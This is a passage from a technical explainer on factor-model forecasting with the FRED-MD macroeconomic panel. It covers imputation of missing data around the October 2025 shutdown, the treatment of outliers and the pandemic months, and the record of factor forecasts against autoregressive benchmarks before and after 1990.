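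| 5 | 0.041 | Five-year Treasury yield (0.28), building permits in the West (0.21) | Interest rates and housing |
| 6 | 0.036 | Output of consumer goods (0.23), inventories relative to sales (0.17) | Real activity |
| 7 | 0.029 | S&P 500 (0.50), its dividend yield (0.39) | Stock market |
| 8 | 0.024 | Trade-weighted dollar (0.40), Swiss franc (0.28) | Exchange rates |
| All | 0.476 | | |

The factor labels refer to the transformed series. FRED-MD's codes difference prices twice, so the third factor tracks changes in inflation, not its level. The fourth and fifth factors have the same label because they load on the same groups. They explain similar shares of the variance, so their eigenvalues are close and small changes in the data can rotate them into a different mixture. The second and third factors' shares are even closer, so their order could easily switch.

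The real-activity factor is the most robust. *Likelihood-Based Ergodicity Transformations in Time Series Analysis* (2026) extracted factors from FRED-QD using the official transformation codes and two alternative sets. Real activity came first and prices second in all three versions, but the third factor changed with the transformation. The later factors also depend on the sample period. In the commercial panel ending in 2003, the sixth factor was mostly bank reserves and money, and the stock-market factor was eighth. In the version ending in 2011, after the financial crisis, the stock-market factor was sixth.

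The first factor, which economists call the business cycle, explains only 16% of the variance, but that share depends heavily on which series are in the panel. Dunson hand-picked 100 widely reported quarterly series, and in data from 1996 to 2020 the first component explained 41%. Quarterly averages also smooth out some of the monthly noise, and that short sample includes the pandemic quarters, when almost every series moved at once.

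The explained share of variance also differs widely from the average for many series. The eight factors explain more than half the variance of 68 series and between a quarter and a half for another 27. Housing starts, manufacturing output and building permits are among the best explained. The factors explain housing well even though none is specific to it, because several each explain part of its variance.

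The 22 mostly idiosyncratic series at the other end include property loans, business loans, and the prices of clothing and medical care. New claims for unemployment benefits are also among the series the factors explain least, which is surprising because economists watch claims closely as an early sign of recession. The likely reason is that claims were not seasonally adjusted at the time. The consumer price index for durable goods was not adjusted either, and a forecaster who dropped these two series as uninformative would have been reacting to seasonal variation.

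### A business-cycle index from the first factor

McCracken and Ng proposed the running total of the first factor, which matched the recession dates far better than the factor itself, as a business-cycle index:

Index in month t = F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₜ

Here the subscripts are months, and F is the first factor. The index peaked before each recession in the sample, including those of 1990 and 2001, which had been hard to forecast, and reached its low point just after each recession ended. Dropping the four series with long gaps made almost no difference.

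The index misclassified a third of expansion dates as recessions. The sample has about 90 recession months and 565 expansion months, so that is roughly 190 false alarms, about twice the number of recession months. The index turns down too early and too often to serve as a recession signal by itself.

The index also fails in the latest month, which matters most to a forecaster. Standardising gives every series a mean of zero over the whole sample, so the running total of any weighted sum of the series is zero by the last month. The index must therefore end at zero whether the economy is growing or shrinking. McCracken and Ng tried two remedies. They subtracted from each value only the average of the data up to that month, which kept the match with recession months at 98% but lowered the match with expansions from 67% to 58%. They also re-estimated the factor every month from 1970 and added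 up only the latest value from each estimate. Both versions can end at values other than zero, but they still use revised data.

### Static and dynamic factors

The principal components described so far are static: each series responds only to this month's factors. A static model can handle delays by treating a lagged factor as an extra factor. If a single shock affects orders at once and employment a month later, the panel appears to have two factors. Dynamic principal components, which Mario Forni and three colleagues introduced in 2000, count the shock only once. The method separates the co-movement of the series into cycles of different lengths and computes eigenvectors for each length. The number of dynamic factors is the number of eigenvalues that keep growing as more series are added to the panel. The resulting factors average over future months as well as past ones, so they can be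 used to study history but cannot be computed at the end of the sample, where forecasts start. In 2005, Forni and his colleagues published a version for forecasting that uses only past and current data.

Another approach is to model how the factor evolves, for example Fₜ = aFₜ₋₁ + shock, and estimate it with the Kalman filter. Each month, the filter predicts the factor from its previous value, compares the implied values of the series with the actual data, and corrects the prediction. Series with little idiosyncratic noise get more weight in the correction, and missing values are left out of it. This approach requires more assumptions, which can be wrong. Kim and Lee fitted a model with such dynamics and two factors to 149 Korean series over 64 quarters, but their proofs cover only the static version. McCracken and Ng chose static factors for FRED-MD and observed that static and dynamic factors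 usually have similar properties. For a panel with several hundred months of data, the static estimate is a reasonable default, and any software that computes eigenvectors can produce it.

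## Handling missing months and extreme values

Principal components analysis needs a value for every series in every month, and FRED-MD always has some gaps. In the April 2015 file, McCracken and Ng counted nine series with missing values at the start of the sample and twelve with missing values at the end. Researchers often delete extreme values too, which creates more gaps to fill.

### Where the gaps come from

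Some series start late, such as new orders for consumer goods, which begin in 1992. Others end, and the St. Louis Fed must then splice them to a successor series or remove them.

The most recent months have gaps because agencies publish at different speeds. Interest rates are known the day a month ends, while business inventories come out about six weeks later. Forecasters call the resulting uneven end of the panel the ragged edge. The price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 had a lag of about six months in 2015. Consumer sentiment is available early, but the St. Louis Fed has left the latest value out of FRED-MD since January 2016 under an agreement with the source.

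Finally, there are months that nobody measured, like October 2025 for consumer prices and unemployment. Waiting doesn't help with these.

### The EM procedure

McCracken and Ng fill the gaps with a version of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm that Stock and Watson described in 2002. It alternates between estimating the factors and using them to estimate the missing values:

1. Standardise each transformed series using its observed values, and put a zero, which is now the series mean, in every gap.
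2. Estimate the factors and loadings by principal components.
3. Replace each fill with the value that the factors imply, the sum of the series' loadings times the factors that month.
4. Convert the fills back to the series' own units, recalculate its mean and standard deviation with the fills included, and standardise again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the factors stop changing.

In the earlier example with three series, every pair had a correlation of 0.6, so each fitted value is the average of the three series that month. Suppose two of them stand at 1.0 and 0.5 and the third is missing. One gap in a long sample barely changes the loadings, so we can hold them fixed. If we fill the gap with 0, the average is 0.50. We use that as the next fill and get 0.67, then 0.72 and 0.74, and the sequence converges to 0.75, the average of the two observed series. This value is a little too high because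 part of that average is noise. A regression of the third series on the other two would predict 0.56. In a panel of 126 series, most of the noise cancels, and the two methods give nearly the same value.

Filling missing months with values predicted from the factors assumes that, in those months, the series responds to the factors as it does in the others and its idiosyncratic component is zero. If the factors explain little of a series, the filled values are therefore close to its historical mean.

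Filling missing values with estimates from the factors does little harm in a single month, but it matters for a long gap. Suppose half of a series is missing and the factors explain 25% of its variance. The filled half has only a quarter of the normal variance and the factors fit it perfectly, so they appear to explain 40% of the variance of the completed series. The series then looks more closely tied to the business cycle than it is, and gets more weight in the factors. FRED-MD has few gaps this long, and McCracken and Ng's activity index hardly changed when they dropped the four series that have them.

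The procedure also ignores the series' own neighbouring months. This is a serious weakness for housing starts, which FRED-MD keeps in log levels. They change slowly, so last month's value is a better guide than the rest of the panel. Filling gaps this way also assumes that the reason a value is missing is unrelated to the value itself. Two commercial paper series, which measure what companies pay for short-term borrowing, have no value for April 2020. If the market was too disrupted to produce a rate, an estimate based on the usual relationships between series will probably miss the disruption.

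### Other ways to fill a gap

The simplest alternative is to drop every incomplete series. This avoids imputing values, but it can discard sixty years of data because one month is missing. Carrying the last value forward keeps the series but assumes that the value did not change. For a price index, this records zero inflation in the missing month and two months' worth in the next.

Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno showed in 2014 how to estimate a dynamic factor model by maximum likelihood with any pattern of gaps. Their method runs the Kalman filter forwards through the data, skipping missing values, and then makes a backward pass so that estimates for earlier months also use later data. It also allows the idiosyncratic components to be persistent, so the fill for a series draws on its own neighbouring values as well as on the other series. This suits the ragged edge well. However, the forecaster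 has to specify how the factors and the idiosyncratic components evolve, and errors in that specification affect the fills.

Ercument Cahan, Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed a non-iterative method in 2023. They estimate the factors from the complete series only, regress each incomplete series on those factors over the months it covers, and fill the gaps with the fitted values. Long gaps therefore can't distort the first estimate of the factors, though there must be enough complete series to estimate them well. The filled values still lack idiosyncratic noise, which makes variances and covariances too small. To correct this, Cahan, Bai and Ng add randomly drawn residuals to the filled values many times and average the resulting covariances.

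### October 2025

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. According to the FRED Blog's *A blank space* (2026), this 43-day lapse in funding was the longest on record. Agencies later filled many, but not all, of the resulting gaps in their data.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has confirmed that some October 2025 data are permanently missing. It could not collect that month's survey data for the consumer price index (CPI) and published October values only for a few indices built from other sources, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. The BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* states that the household survey, which measures unemployment, has no October estimates and that nobody collected the data afterwards. Employers' payroll figures for October survived, and the BLS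 scheduled them for publication with November's.

Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, counted 21 FRED-MD series with no value for October 2025. The ten consumer price indices, nine household-survey series, the ratio of job vacancies to unemployment, and the money supply adjusted for consumer prices would account for all 21. If these are the missing series, differencing turns the 21 gaps into 52, because the ten price indices are differenced twice and lose three months each, while the other eleven lose two each.

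Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data*, did not fill in missing values. They kept the longest panel without gaps from the June 2026 file, which left 119 series from January 1960 to September 2025. The loss is small for their purpose, which is to date past shifts in the averages of the series. A forecaster who did the same in June 2026 would be predicting from factors about eight months old. Dropping the 21 series instead would keep the recent months but remove the unemployment rate and half of the price group from the factors.

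Montes-Galdón interpolated the raw data before applying the transformation codes. For series in logs this splits the change from September to November into two equal growth rates. The Cleveland Fed's *Methodological approach interpolating missing October 2025 CPI data* gives the same calculation for its measures of median and trimmed-mean inflation:

monthly growth = (November index / September index)^(1/2) − 1

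The seasonally adjusted CPI rose by 0.2% over those two months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2025), so interpolation gives 0.1% for each. The US Treasury also needed an October figure, because payments on its inflation-protected bonds follow the unadjusted CPI. Its fallback rule applies the average monthly inflation rate of the previous twelve months, which was 0.25%, according to Tipswatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025).

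This table applies three fills to the seasonally adjusted index, and assumes inflation of 0.3% in both September and December. All figures are in per cent or percentage points:

| Fill for October | October inflation | November inflation | Code 6, October | Code 6, November | Code 6, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Interpolation | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
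| Previous trend (0.25%) | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The value filled in for October affects three values in the panel, and whether November's is positive, zero or negative depends on how October is filled. Interpolation gives a code 6 value of zero in November because it makes the two monthly rates equal by construction, but it preserves the known two-month change. The EM procedure does not, because it is applied after the transformation and treats October, November and December as three separate gaps, without using the published November index to fill them.

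Interpolation also requires the November figure, which came out on 18 December, so in a real-time test it would give a forecaster in early December information that nobody had. The Cleveland Fed avoided this in its model of current inflation. *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) describes how the bank filled October with the model's own estimates as of 17 December and derived November's inflation from the published November index. The resulting rates for both months depend on the model.

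#### Fills inside the published data

Some of the numbers around the gap are also partly imputed. When a price is missing, the BLS normally estimates it from similar items observed in the same month, much as factor-based imputation does on a larger scale. In October there were no such items, so the BLS carried forward the last collected price. Rents are surveyed every six months, so it used the figures from April, and the rent index did not change in October.

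Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measured the effect in *Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI* (2026). Under their alternative imputations, rents rose 0.24% to 0.53% in October, and the equivalent measure for homeowners rose 0.27% to 0.59%. The published indices stayed too low until April 2026, when the BLS surveyed the same homes again. The published rent index then rose 0.49% in one month, but would have risen 0.23% if October had been interpolated.

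Together these two components make up about a third of the CPI, so the overall November index was probably 0.1% to 0.2% too low, a large error compared with a two-month rise of 0.2%. Interpolating between September and November carries this error into the October value. Data that extend beyond April 2026 also contain a false rise in inflation in April and a false fall in May.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) produces separate consumption price indices, four of which are in FRED-MD. According to a news report carried by the US radio station WKZO, the BEA planned to use the average of the September and November CPIs wherever October's was missing. These four series therefore look complete, but their October values are largely interpolated. If the EM procedure then fills in the October CPI from the other price series, it partly reproduces the BEA's interpolation.

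The household survey has a milder version of the problem. Its November response rate was 64.0%, the lowest on record. Lower response and a change in the weighting together raised the standard error of the unemployment rate by about 10%. Interpolating October's unemployment rate from November's carries the extra noise into the October estimate.

### The outlier rule

McCracken and Ng delete a transformed value if it lies more than ten interquartile ranges from the series' median. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so a few extreme values hardly affect it, unlike the standard deviation. The EM procedure then fills in the deleted values as it does other missing values.

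The outlier rule is lenient because ten interquartile ranges are about 13.5 standard deviations in normally distributed data, which would almost never produce values that extreme. Applying the rule to the 2015 panel still reduced the estimated number of factors from nine to eight. In later work on quarterly data, McCracken and Ng found that outliers had little effect on the dominant factors but changed how much individual series influenced them. They first issued that paper in March 2020, so the result does not cover the pandemic.

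### What spring 2020 does to the factors

In April 2020, US non-farm employment fell by about 14%. If its monthly growth normally has a standard deviation of 0.2%, that is a move of 70 standard deviations. In a sample of 800 months, this one month contributes about six times as much variance as all the others together. Standardising the series with April 2020 included therefore shrinks the values for ordinary months to less than 40% of what they would be without it.

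The month also creates correlations. Take two series that are unrelated in all other months but make an equally large move together in one:

| Size of the joint move, in normal standard deviations | Correlation over 800 months | Correlation over 120 months |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 70 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Principal components analysis works from these correlations. With the pandemic months included, the first factor can mostly reflect which series the lockdowns hit hardest, a pattern that differs from earlier recessions. The outlier rule would not flag a move of 13 standard deviations in normally distributed data, but the first row shows that such a move would still dominate a ten-year window.

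These months also affect other statistics. Wang and colleagues searched FRED-MD for shifts in the series' averages, and all six of their new procedures placed one in May or June 2020. Some averages may have shifted then, but a collapse and rebound this large could alone produce that result.

### Remedies for the pandemic months

The outlier rule would delete many of the April 2020 values and fill them in using the series that moved less, making the month look like an ordinary bad one. This helps when estimating the loadings, but it would have worked poorly for forecasting in May 2020 because it removes the information that employment had collapsed.

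Excluding the months from the estimation has a similar effect. Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song reported in 2021 that excluding a few extreme months was a promising way to estimate a vector autoregression (VAR) after the pandemic began. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri agreed in 2022 that dropping these months may be acceptable for estimating coefficients, but found that it greatly understates the uncertainty of forecasts. Both results come from VARs, though the argument about uncertainty applies to factor models too.

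A second approach is to model the pandemic separately. Serena Ng (2021) treated it as a new kind of shock. She used indicators of the disease's spread as control variables, removing their estimated effect from each series before estimating the factors. The responses to ordinary economic shocks then looked much as they had before 2020, while those to the pandemic shock were larger and faded sooner. Her method assumes a stable relation between the indicators and the economy, which is doubtful because later waves of infection did less economic damage than the first. Maroz, Stock and Watson (2021) instead added a pandemic factor to the usual ones and found that it captured much of the unusual co-movement, though the loadings on such a factor are estimated from very few months of data.

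Researchers can also keep every month but limit the influence of extreme values. Montes-Galdón does this by assuming that inflation surprises follow a Student t distribution, which makes very large errors more probable and so reduces their effect on the estimates. Dijk and Cho instead change the data. They choose a limit τ by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on data held out from the estimation, and replace any value beyond ±τ with the nearer limit. With τ = 4, −30 becomes −4, while 2 stays as it is. This keeps a crash in the data as a bad month, whereas the outlier rule would remove it.

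Truncation does little harm when it is unnecessary. In Dijk and Cho's simulations without factors, it raised the error in the estimated VAR coefficients by at most 6% when the shocks were normally distributed. With the most extreme shocks they tried, it reduced the error by 31% to 84%.

They then forecast 108 FRED-MD series one month ahead, using rolling ten-year windows up to 2023. Truncation affected the estimated factors and coefficients, but the part of each forecast due to the factors still started from the latest untruncated data. They compared the absolute errors with and without truncation, using a test that looks for periods in which one method does better. The test favoured truncation for 54 series and the ordinary method for three, with no significant difference for the other 51. Finding 54 is far more than chance would produce, but a single episode can be enough to include a series,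 so the result does not show that truncation forecasts half the panel better on average.

The gains from truncation were largest when a crisis lay inside the estimation window, not while it was happening. Truncation did better for the federal funds rate in the early part of the sample, which includes the very high rates of the early 1980s, and for the unemployment rate and the M1 money supply after the jumps of 2020. With a ten-year window, April 2020 stays in the estimation sample until 2030.

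## The forecasting equation with factors and its record

After estimating the factors, a forecaster needs only an ordinary regression to make the forecast. The regression also includes the target's past values, so the factors help only if they contain information that an autoregression (AR) lacks. They usually do in tests that begin in 1970, but much of that success comes from the years before 1990. Since then, the factors have often made inflation forecasts worse.

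### From factors to a forecast

For a forecast h months ahead, Stock and Watson estimated this equation by least squares in their 2002 experiment:

yʰₜ₊ₕ = a + β₁Fₜ + … + βₘFₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + γ₁yₜ + … + γₚyₜ₋ₚ₊₁ + error

- yʰₜ₊ₕ is the target, such as the growth of industrial production over the next h months.
- a is a constant.
- Fₜ holds this month's factors, and the other F terms hold their values in earlier months. With k factors, each β is a list of k coefficients.
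- yₜ is the target's latest monthly growth rate, and the other y terms are earlier ones.

The equation without the F terms is the AR benchmark, so comparing the two shows what the factors add. The full equation has 1 + km + p coefficients, and Stock and Watson allowed up to 19 in the version with lagged factors.

Suppose the estimated equation for output growth over the next year is 2.5 + 1.5F₁ + 1.0F₂ + 0.1y, where F₁ and F₂ are the factors and y is last month's output growth at an annual rate. If the factors are −1.0 and −0.5 and y is 2%, the forecast is 2.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7%.

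#### The target for output and for inflation

For industrial production (IP), the target is average growth at an annual rate:

yʰₜ₊ₕ = (1200/h) × ln(IPₜ₊ₕ/IPₜ)

At twelve months the multiplier is 100, so a rise in the index from 100 to 103 gives 2.96%. At six months it is 200, because doubling half a year's growth gives an annual rate. The y terms on the right side of the equation are monthly log changes multiplied by 1,200.

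For consumer prices the target is

yʰₜ₊ₕ = (1200/h) × ln(CPIₜ₊ₕ/CPIₜ) − 1200 × ln(CPIₜ/CPIₜ₋₁)

The forecast target is average inflation over the next h months minus inflation in the latest month. If prices rose at an annual rate of 3.6% last month and rise 2.4% over the coming year, the target is −1.2 percentage points. The y terms on the right side of the equation are monthly changes in inflation. This form follows from treating log prices as I(2), as FRED-MD's codes do.

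To turn the result into an inflation forecast, the forecaster adds back the latest month's inflation, and the lagged changes correct for an unusual month. With πₜ for the latest month's inflation and one lagged change, the forecast apart from the constant and factors is

πₜ + γ₁(πₜ − πₜ₋₁)

If γ₁ is −0.5, this is the average of the last two months. With six lagged changes, the regression can average over seven months.

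#### Choosing the lags

Stock and Watson chose the number of factors and lags with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a regression with q coefficients and n observations, it is

BIC = ln(average squared residual) + q × ln(n)/n

The forecaster picks the version with the lowest value. To be worth including, an extra coefficient has to reduce the average squared residual by about 4% with 120 observations, or 1.4% with 450. The formula is based on independent observations, so it tends to allow too many coefficients when the targets are overlapping twelve-month growth rates.

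In the version with lagged factors, Stock and Watson compared 84 combinations every month: one to four factors, one to three months of each, and zero to six lags of the target. McCracken and Ng chose the lags once, from data for 1960 to 2003, and used the same equation at every date.

The BIC selects only the factors that help predict one target, whereas the criteria for the number of factors in the panel estimate how many are needed to describe its 126 series. McCracken and Ng found eight factors in FRED-MD but used just one or two in their forecasting equations.

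#### Direct and iterated forecasts

The equation above gives a direct forecast, with a separate regression for each horizon. An iterated forecast applies a one-month model repeatedly, using each prediction to make the next. For example, if a series is expected to keep half of its deviation from normal each month, an iterated forecast predicts that one eighth of the deviation will remain after three months.

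Iterating is more precise if the one-month model is right, but it can compound the errors of a wrong one. Massimiliano Marcellino, Stock and Watson compared the two approaches in 2006 on about 170 US series. Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate for small models based on a series' own past, especially with many lags and at long horizons.

Iterating a forecast that uses factors also requires a model to predict them. Martin, Luati and colleagues predicted eight FRED-MD factors with a VAR that had about four lags on average, or roughly 256 coefficients, in *Factor-Driven Network Informed Restricted Vector Autoregression* (2025). Stock and Watson chose direct forecasts to avoid estimating so many coefficients.

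#### Factor-augmented VARs

A factor-augmented VAR (FAVAR) combines estimated factors and a few observed series in one VAR. Ben Bernanke, Jean Boivin and Piotr Eliasz used it in 2005 to study monetary policy with a panel of 120 series. A model with three factors and the federal funds rate needs only 16 coefficients for each lag, and the loadings convert the factors' movements into a response for every series in the panel. In small VARs, a rise in interest rates often appears to raise prices, probably because the central bank reacts to signs of inflation that the model leaves out. Adding factors reduced this apparent effect. A FAVAR can produce iterated forecasts, but economists mostly use it to trace the effects of policy.

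#### Forecast intervals

Estimating the factors adds two sources of uncertainty to a forecast: noise in the regression coefficients and error in the latest month's factor values. Bai and Ng showed in 2006 that the usual standard errors for the coefficients remain valid if √T/N is close to zero. For McCracken and Ng's FRED-MD panel of 134 series (N) and 658 months (T), the ratio is 0.19. With 30 series it would be 0.86, and Sílvia Gonçalves and Benoit Perron showed in 2014 that the coefficient estimates can be biased when the ratio is not small. The error in the latest factor values adds a variance proportional to 1/N. In an interval for the outcome itself, both effects are usually small compared with the variance of future shocks. An interval for the expected outcome excludes those shocks, so the error in the factor values can be ignored there only if T/N is also small, and in FRED-MD it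 is about 5.

### The forecasts for 1970 to 1998

Stock and Watson tested the method on eight monthly targets, four measures of real activity and four price indices, at horizons of six, twelve and 24 months. They compared the factor forecasts with the AR and with three other benchmarks:

- a VAR with real activity, inflation and the three-month Treasury bill rate
- a regression on well-known leading indicators, eleven for real activity and eight for inflation
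- for inflation only, a Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from unemployment.

This table shows forecast results at a twelve-month horizon. The last four columns are MSE ratios against the AR. In the "BIC" column, the criterion determines the number of factors, their lags and the lags of the target. The last two columns fix the number of factors and use only their current values.

| Target | AR's typical error, percentage points | Leading indicators | Factors, BIC | AR plus one factor | AR plus two factors |
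|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 4.9 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| Real personal income | 2.7 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Employment | 1.7 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| Consumer price index (CPI) | 2.1 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Consumption prices | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| CPI without food and energy | 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
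| Producer prices | 3.3 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

For industrial production, the ratio of 0.57 means that the typical error fell from 4.9 to 3.7 percentage points, a large gain for a target this hard to predict.

A single factor did not improve forecasts of real activity, but adding a second produced most of the gain. The first factor mainly measures current output and employment, and the AR already has that kind of information in the target's own lags. The second factor is related to interest rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation. Spreads reflect what investors expect, so they can add information that past output does not contain.

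One factor was enough to forecast inflation. It supplies information about real activity, which an AR for prices lacks. In 1999, Stock and Watson estimated a factor from real-activity series alone, and its inflation forecasts had MSEs about 10% below those of the best forecasts in the 2002 experiment. According to Hamilton and colleagues, this finding led to the Chicago Fed National Activity Index, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago still publishes monthly.

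The simple equations often did better than those chosen by the BIC. With two factors, the ratio for employment was 0.77 instead of 0.91, and the one-factor equation did better for all four price indices. Each month's choice of factors and lags depends partly on noise, which can reduce accuracy by more than the flexibility improves it.

Forecasts of real activity were about as good without own lags, so the factors must have captured nearly everything predictable in those series. For prices, dropping the lags raised the ratios to between 1.30 and 2.40. Without lagged changes, the regression can't average over recent months, and the forecast carries all the noise in the latest month's inflation. Producer prices, which had the largest forecast errors of the four, had the worst ratio.

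The factor forecasts also did well at long horizons. For industrial production, the BIC version had ratios of 0.69, 0.57 and 0.57 at 6, 12 and 24 months, while the leading indicators' ratios rose from 0.70 to 0.86 and then 1.09. But 28 years contain only 14 separate two-year periods, so the 24-month result depends on a few business cycles.

Even at twelve months, the ratios are imprecise. The 0.57 for industrial production has a standard error of 0.27, so by itself it isn't conclusive evidence of a gain. Stock and Watson therefore also estimated how much weight a forecaster should give each forecast when averaging the two:

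outcome = w × factor forecast + (1 − w) × AR forecast + error

The weight w would be zero if the factors added nothing. The estimates were 0.76 (standard error 0.13) for industrial production and 0.99 (standard error 0.15) for manufacturing and trade sales. These are much stronger evidence that the factors contained useful information.

### What the FRED-MD factors add

McCracken and Ng (2015) extended the test to 2014 with factors from FRED-MD. They started with an AR, added the first factor with up to three months of values, and then added one month of the second factor. These are the MSE ratios for adding the first factor, with the column heads giving the date of the first forecast:

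| Target | Months ahead | From 1970 | From 1990 | From 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Employment | 1 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| | 12 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| CPI | 1 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| | 12 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| CPI without food and energy | 1 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.54 |
| | 12 | 0.81 | 1.79 | 3.66 |

McCracken and Ng found that, over the whole period since 1970, the first factor produced statistically significant improvements in forecasts for every target and horizon except the CPI at six months. For industrial production, the gain lasted into the later periods, though the test period starting in 2008 is so short that only the one-month result was significant.

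Adding the factor made forecasts of core inflation (the CPI without food and energy) much worse. We can calculate how much worse from the mean squared errors that McCracken and Ng print beside the ratios. These errors belong to the benchmark, although McCracken and Ng describe them as the factor model's. For industrial production one month ahead, for example, multiplying 71.55 by the ratio of 0.88 gives about 63, which is the error they print for the one-factor model when it is the benchmark for two factors.

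From 2008, the AR's MSE for core inflation at twelve months was 0.41, a typical error of 0.64 percentage points. Adding the factor raised the typical error to 1.22 points. The MSE ratio of 3.66 is so large partly because the AR's errors were small, but an extra error of 0.6 points matters a lot when inflation is about 2%.

The employment results at twelve months probably overstate the factor's advantage. The AR benchmark appears to use the lags that the BIC chose for the equation with the factor. If the factor made lagged employment unnecessary in that equation, the AR would have been left without those lags and with no factor to replace them. The errors fit this explanation. In the test from 1990, the AR's MSE more than tripled between the six-month and twelve-month horizons, from 1.33 to 4.22, while the factor model's rose from 1.29 to 2.24. At six months, the factor reduced the MSE by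 only 3%.

The factors also benefited somewhat from hindsight in this test. McCracken and Ng estimated them from data through December 2014 and chose the lags from data up to 2003, so a forecast for 1990 relied on information that was not available then.

#### Before and after 1990

The results from 1970 mix two very different periods. The forecasts made from 1990 on are also part of the longer test, so we can subtract them and work out the error for the earlier years. At twelve months, the test from 1970 has 528 forecasts, of which 240 date from before 1990. For core inflation the AR's MSE was 2.39 over all 528 and 0.35 over the later 288, so for the first 240 it was

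(528 × 2.39 − 288 × 0.35)/240 = 4.84

The same calculation for the other models gives the ratios for 1970–1989 in this table, which could be off by 0.01 or 0.02 because of rounding:

| Target, 12 months ahead | Adding first factor, 1970–1989 | Adding first factor, from 1990 | Adding second factor, 1970–1989 | Adding second factor, from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
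| Employment | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 1.33 |
| CPI | 0.67 | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| CPI without food and energy | 0.72 | 1.79 | 1.03 | 1.42 |

The results for the early years closely match Stock and Watson's. In both studies, the second factor greatly improved forecasts of industrial production, and the first factor reduced the MSE for inflation by about 30%. Stock and Watson's test ended in 1998, and 240 of its 336 twelve-month forecasts date from before 1990.

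Both of these gains disappeared after 1990. Across the twelve combinations of four targets and three horizons, the second factor raised the MSE in ten, left it unchanged in one and reduced it by 1% in the other. Factors did not stop working altogether, since the first factor still helped to forecast real activity. But interest rate spreads became a poor guide to output, and real activity became a poor guide to inflation.

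### Why the gains disappeared

#### A less predictable economy

The decline extended beyond factor models. In 2006, Antonello D'Agostino, Domenico Giannone and Paolo Surico used 131 monthly series to compare forecasts from statistical models with the Federal Reserve staff's internal forecasts and a survey of professional forecasters. All had become much less accurate relative to naive forecasts since the mid-1980s, and none did better than chance beyond the next quarter.

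The economy was also much calmer in those years, which made both models' forecast errors smaller. The ratio of those errors rises only if the predictable part of the economy's movements shrinks more than the rest, because shrinking both errors in the same proportion leaves the ratio unchanged.

Monetary policy could hide the relationship between real activity and later inflation. Suppose a strong economy leads to higher inflation, and the central bank raises interest rates whenever the economy is strong. If it does this well, inflation stays near its target, and a regression of later inflation on real activity shows little or no relationship, even though the underlying mechanism still exists.

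The second factor may also have failed because the federal funds rate was close to zero after 2008, which made spreads over it wide even though the recovery was slow. A model fitted to earlier decades would have predicted strong growth from those spreads. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the second factor had already failed before then. In McCracken and Ng's separate test for 1990 to 2003, the MSE for industrial production at twelve months was 9.2 with one factor and 11.2 with two.

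#### Inflation and simple benchmarks

Simple methods of forecasting inflation had become especially hard to improve on. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian showed in 2001 that, since 1984, assuming that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year would have given better forecasts than standard Phillips curves. Stock and Watson concluded in 2007 that errors in forecasting inflation had become smaller, but that it had become harder to improve on a model based on inflation's own past.

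In the FRED-MD test, the AR model's typical error in forecasting core inflation twelve months ahead was about 2.2 percentage points for 1970–1989 and 0.6 points from 1990 on. The factor model's error fell less, from 1.9 to 0.8 points, so it was more accurate than the AR model in the first period but less accurate in the second.

McCracken and Ng made this worse by estimating the equation at each date on all the data since 1960. The high and variable inflation of the 1970s therefore continued to influence the coefficients decades later, because years with large movements have the most weight in a least-squares regression. If the estimated coefficient on the factor is b but the true value has fallen to zero, the forecast contains a false movement of b times the factor, which adds b² times the factor's variance to the MSE.

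Such an error distorts the forecast most in a deep recession, when the factor is far below its mean. In 2008 and 2009 the factor model would have predicted a large fall in inflation. Core inflation fell, but by much less than its past relation with real activity implied. McCracken and Ng suggest that forecasters may do better with predictors chosen for inflation.

#### Unstable loadings and coefficients

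The factor model itself may also have changed. In 2011, Jörg Breitung and Sandra Eickmeier developed tests for breaks in factor loadings and applied them to a large US panel. They found strong evidence of a break around 1984, at the start of the Great Moderation. In euro-area data they found breaks around the Maastricht Treaty and the transfer of monetary policy to the European Central Bank.

If some series respond more strongly to a factor after 1984 and others less, these changes in the loadings partly cancel when the factor is estimated as a weighted average of a hundred series. This is why Stock and Watson's proof of convergence allows the loadings to drift somewhat. The forecasting equation describes a single target, so a change in its coefficients is not averaged out.

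In 2009 Stock and Watson examined instability in factor models using quarterly US data, with a possible break in 1984. Many factor loadings had changed, but factors estimated from the whole sample still tracked the panel well. The best forecasts often used these factors in a forecasting equation with different coefficients after 1984.

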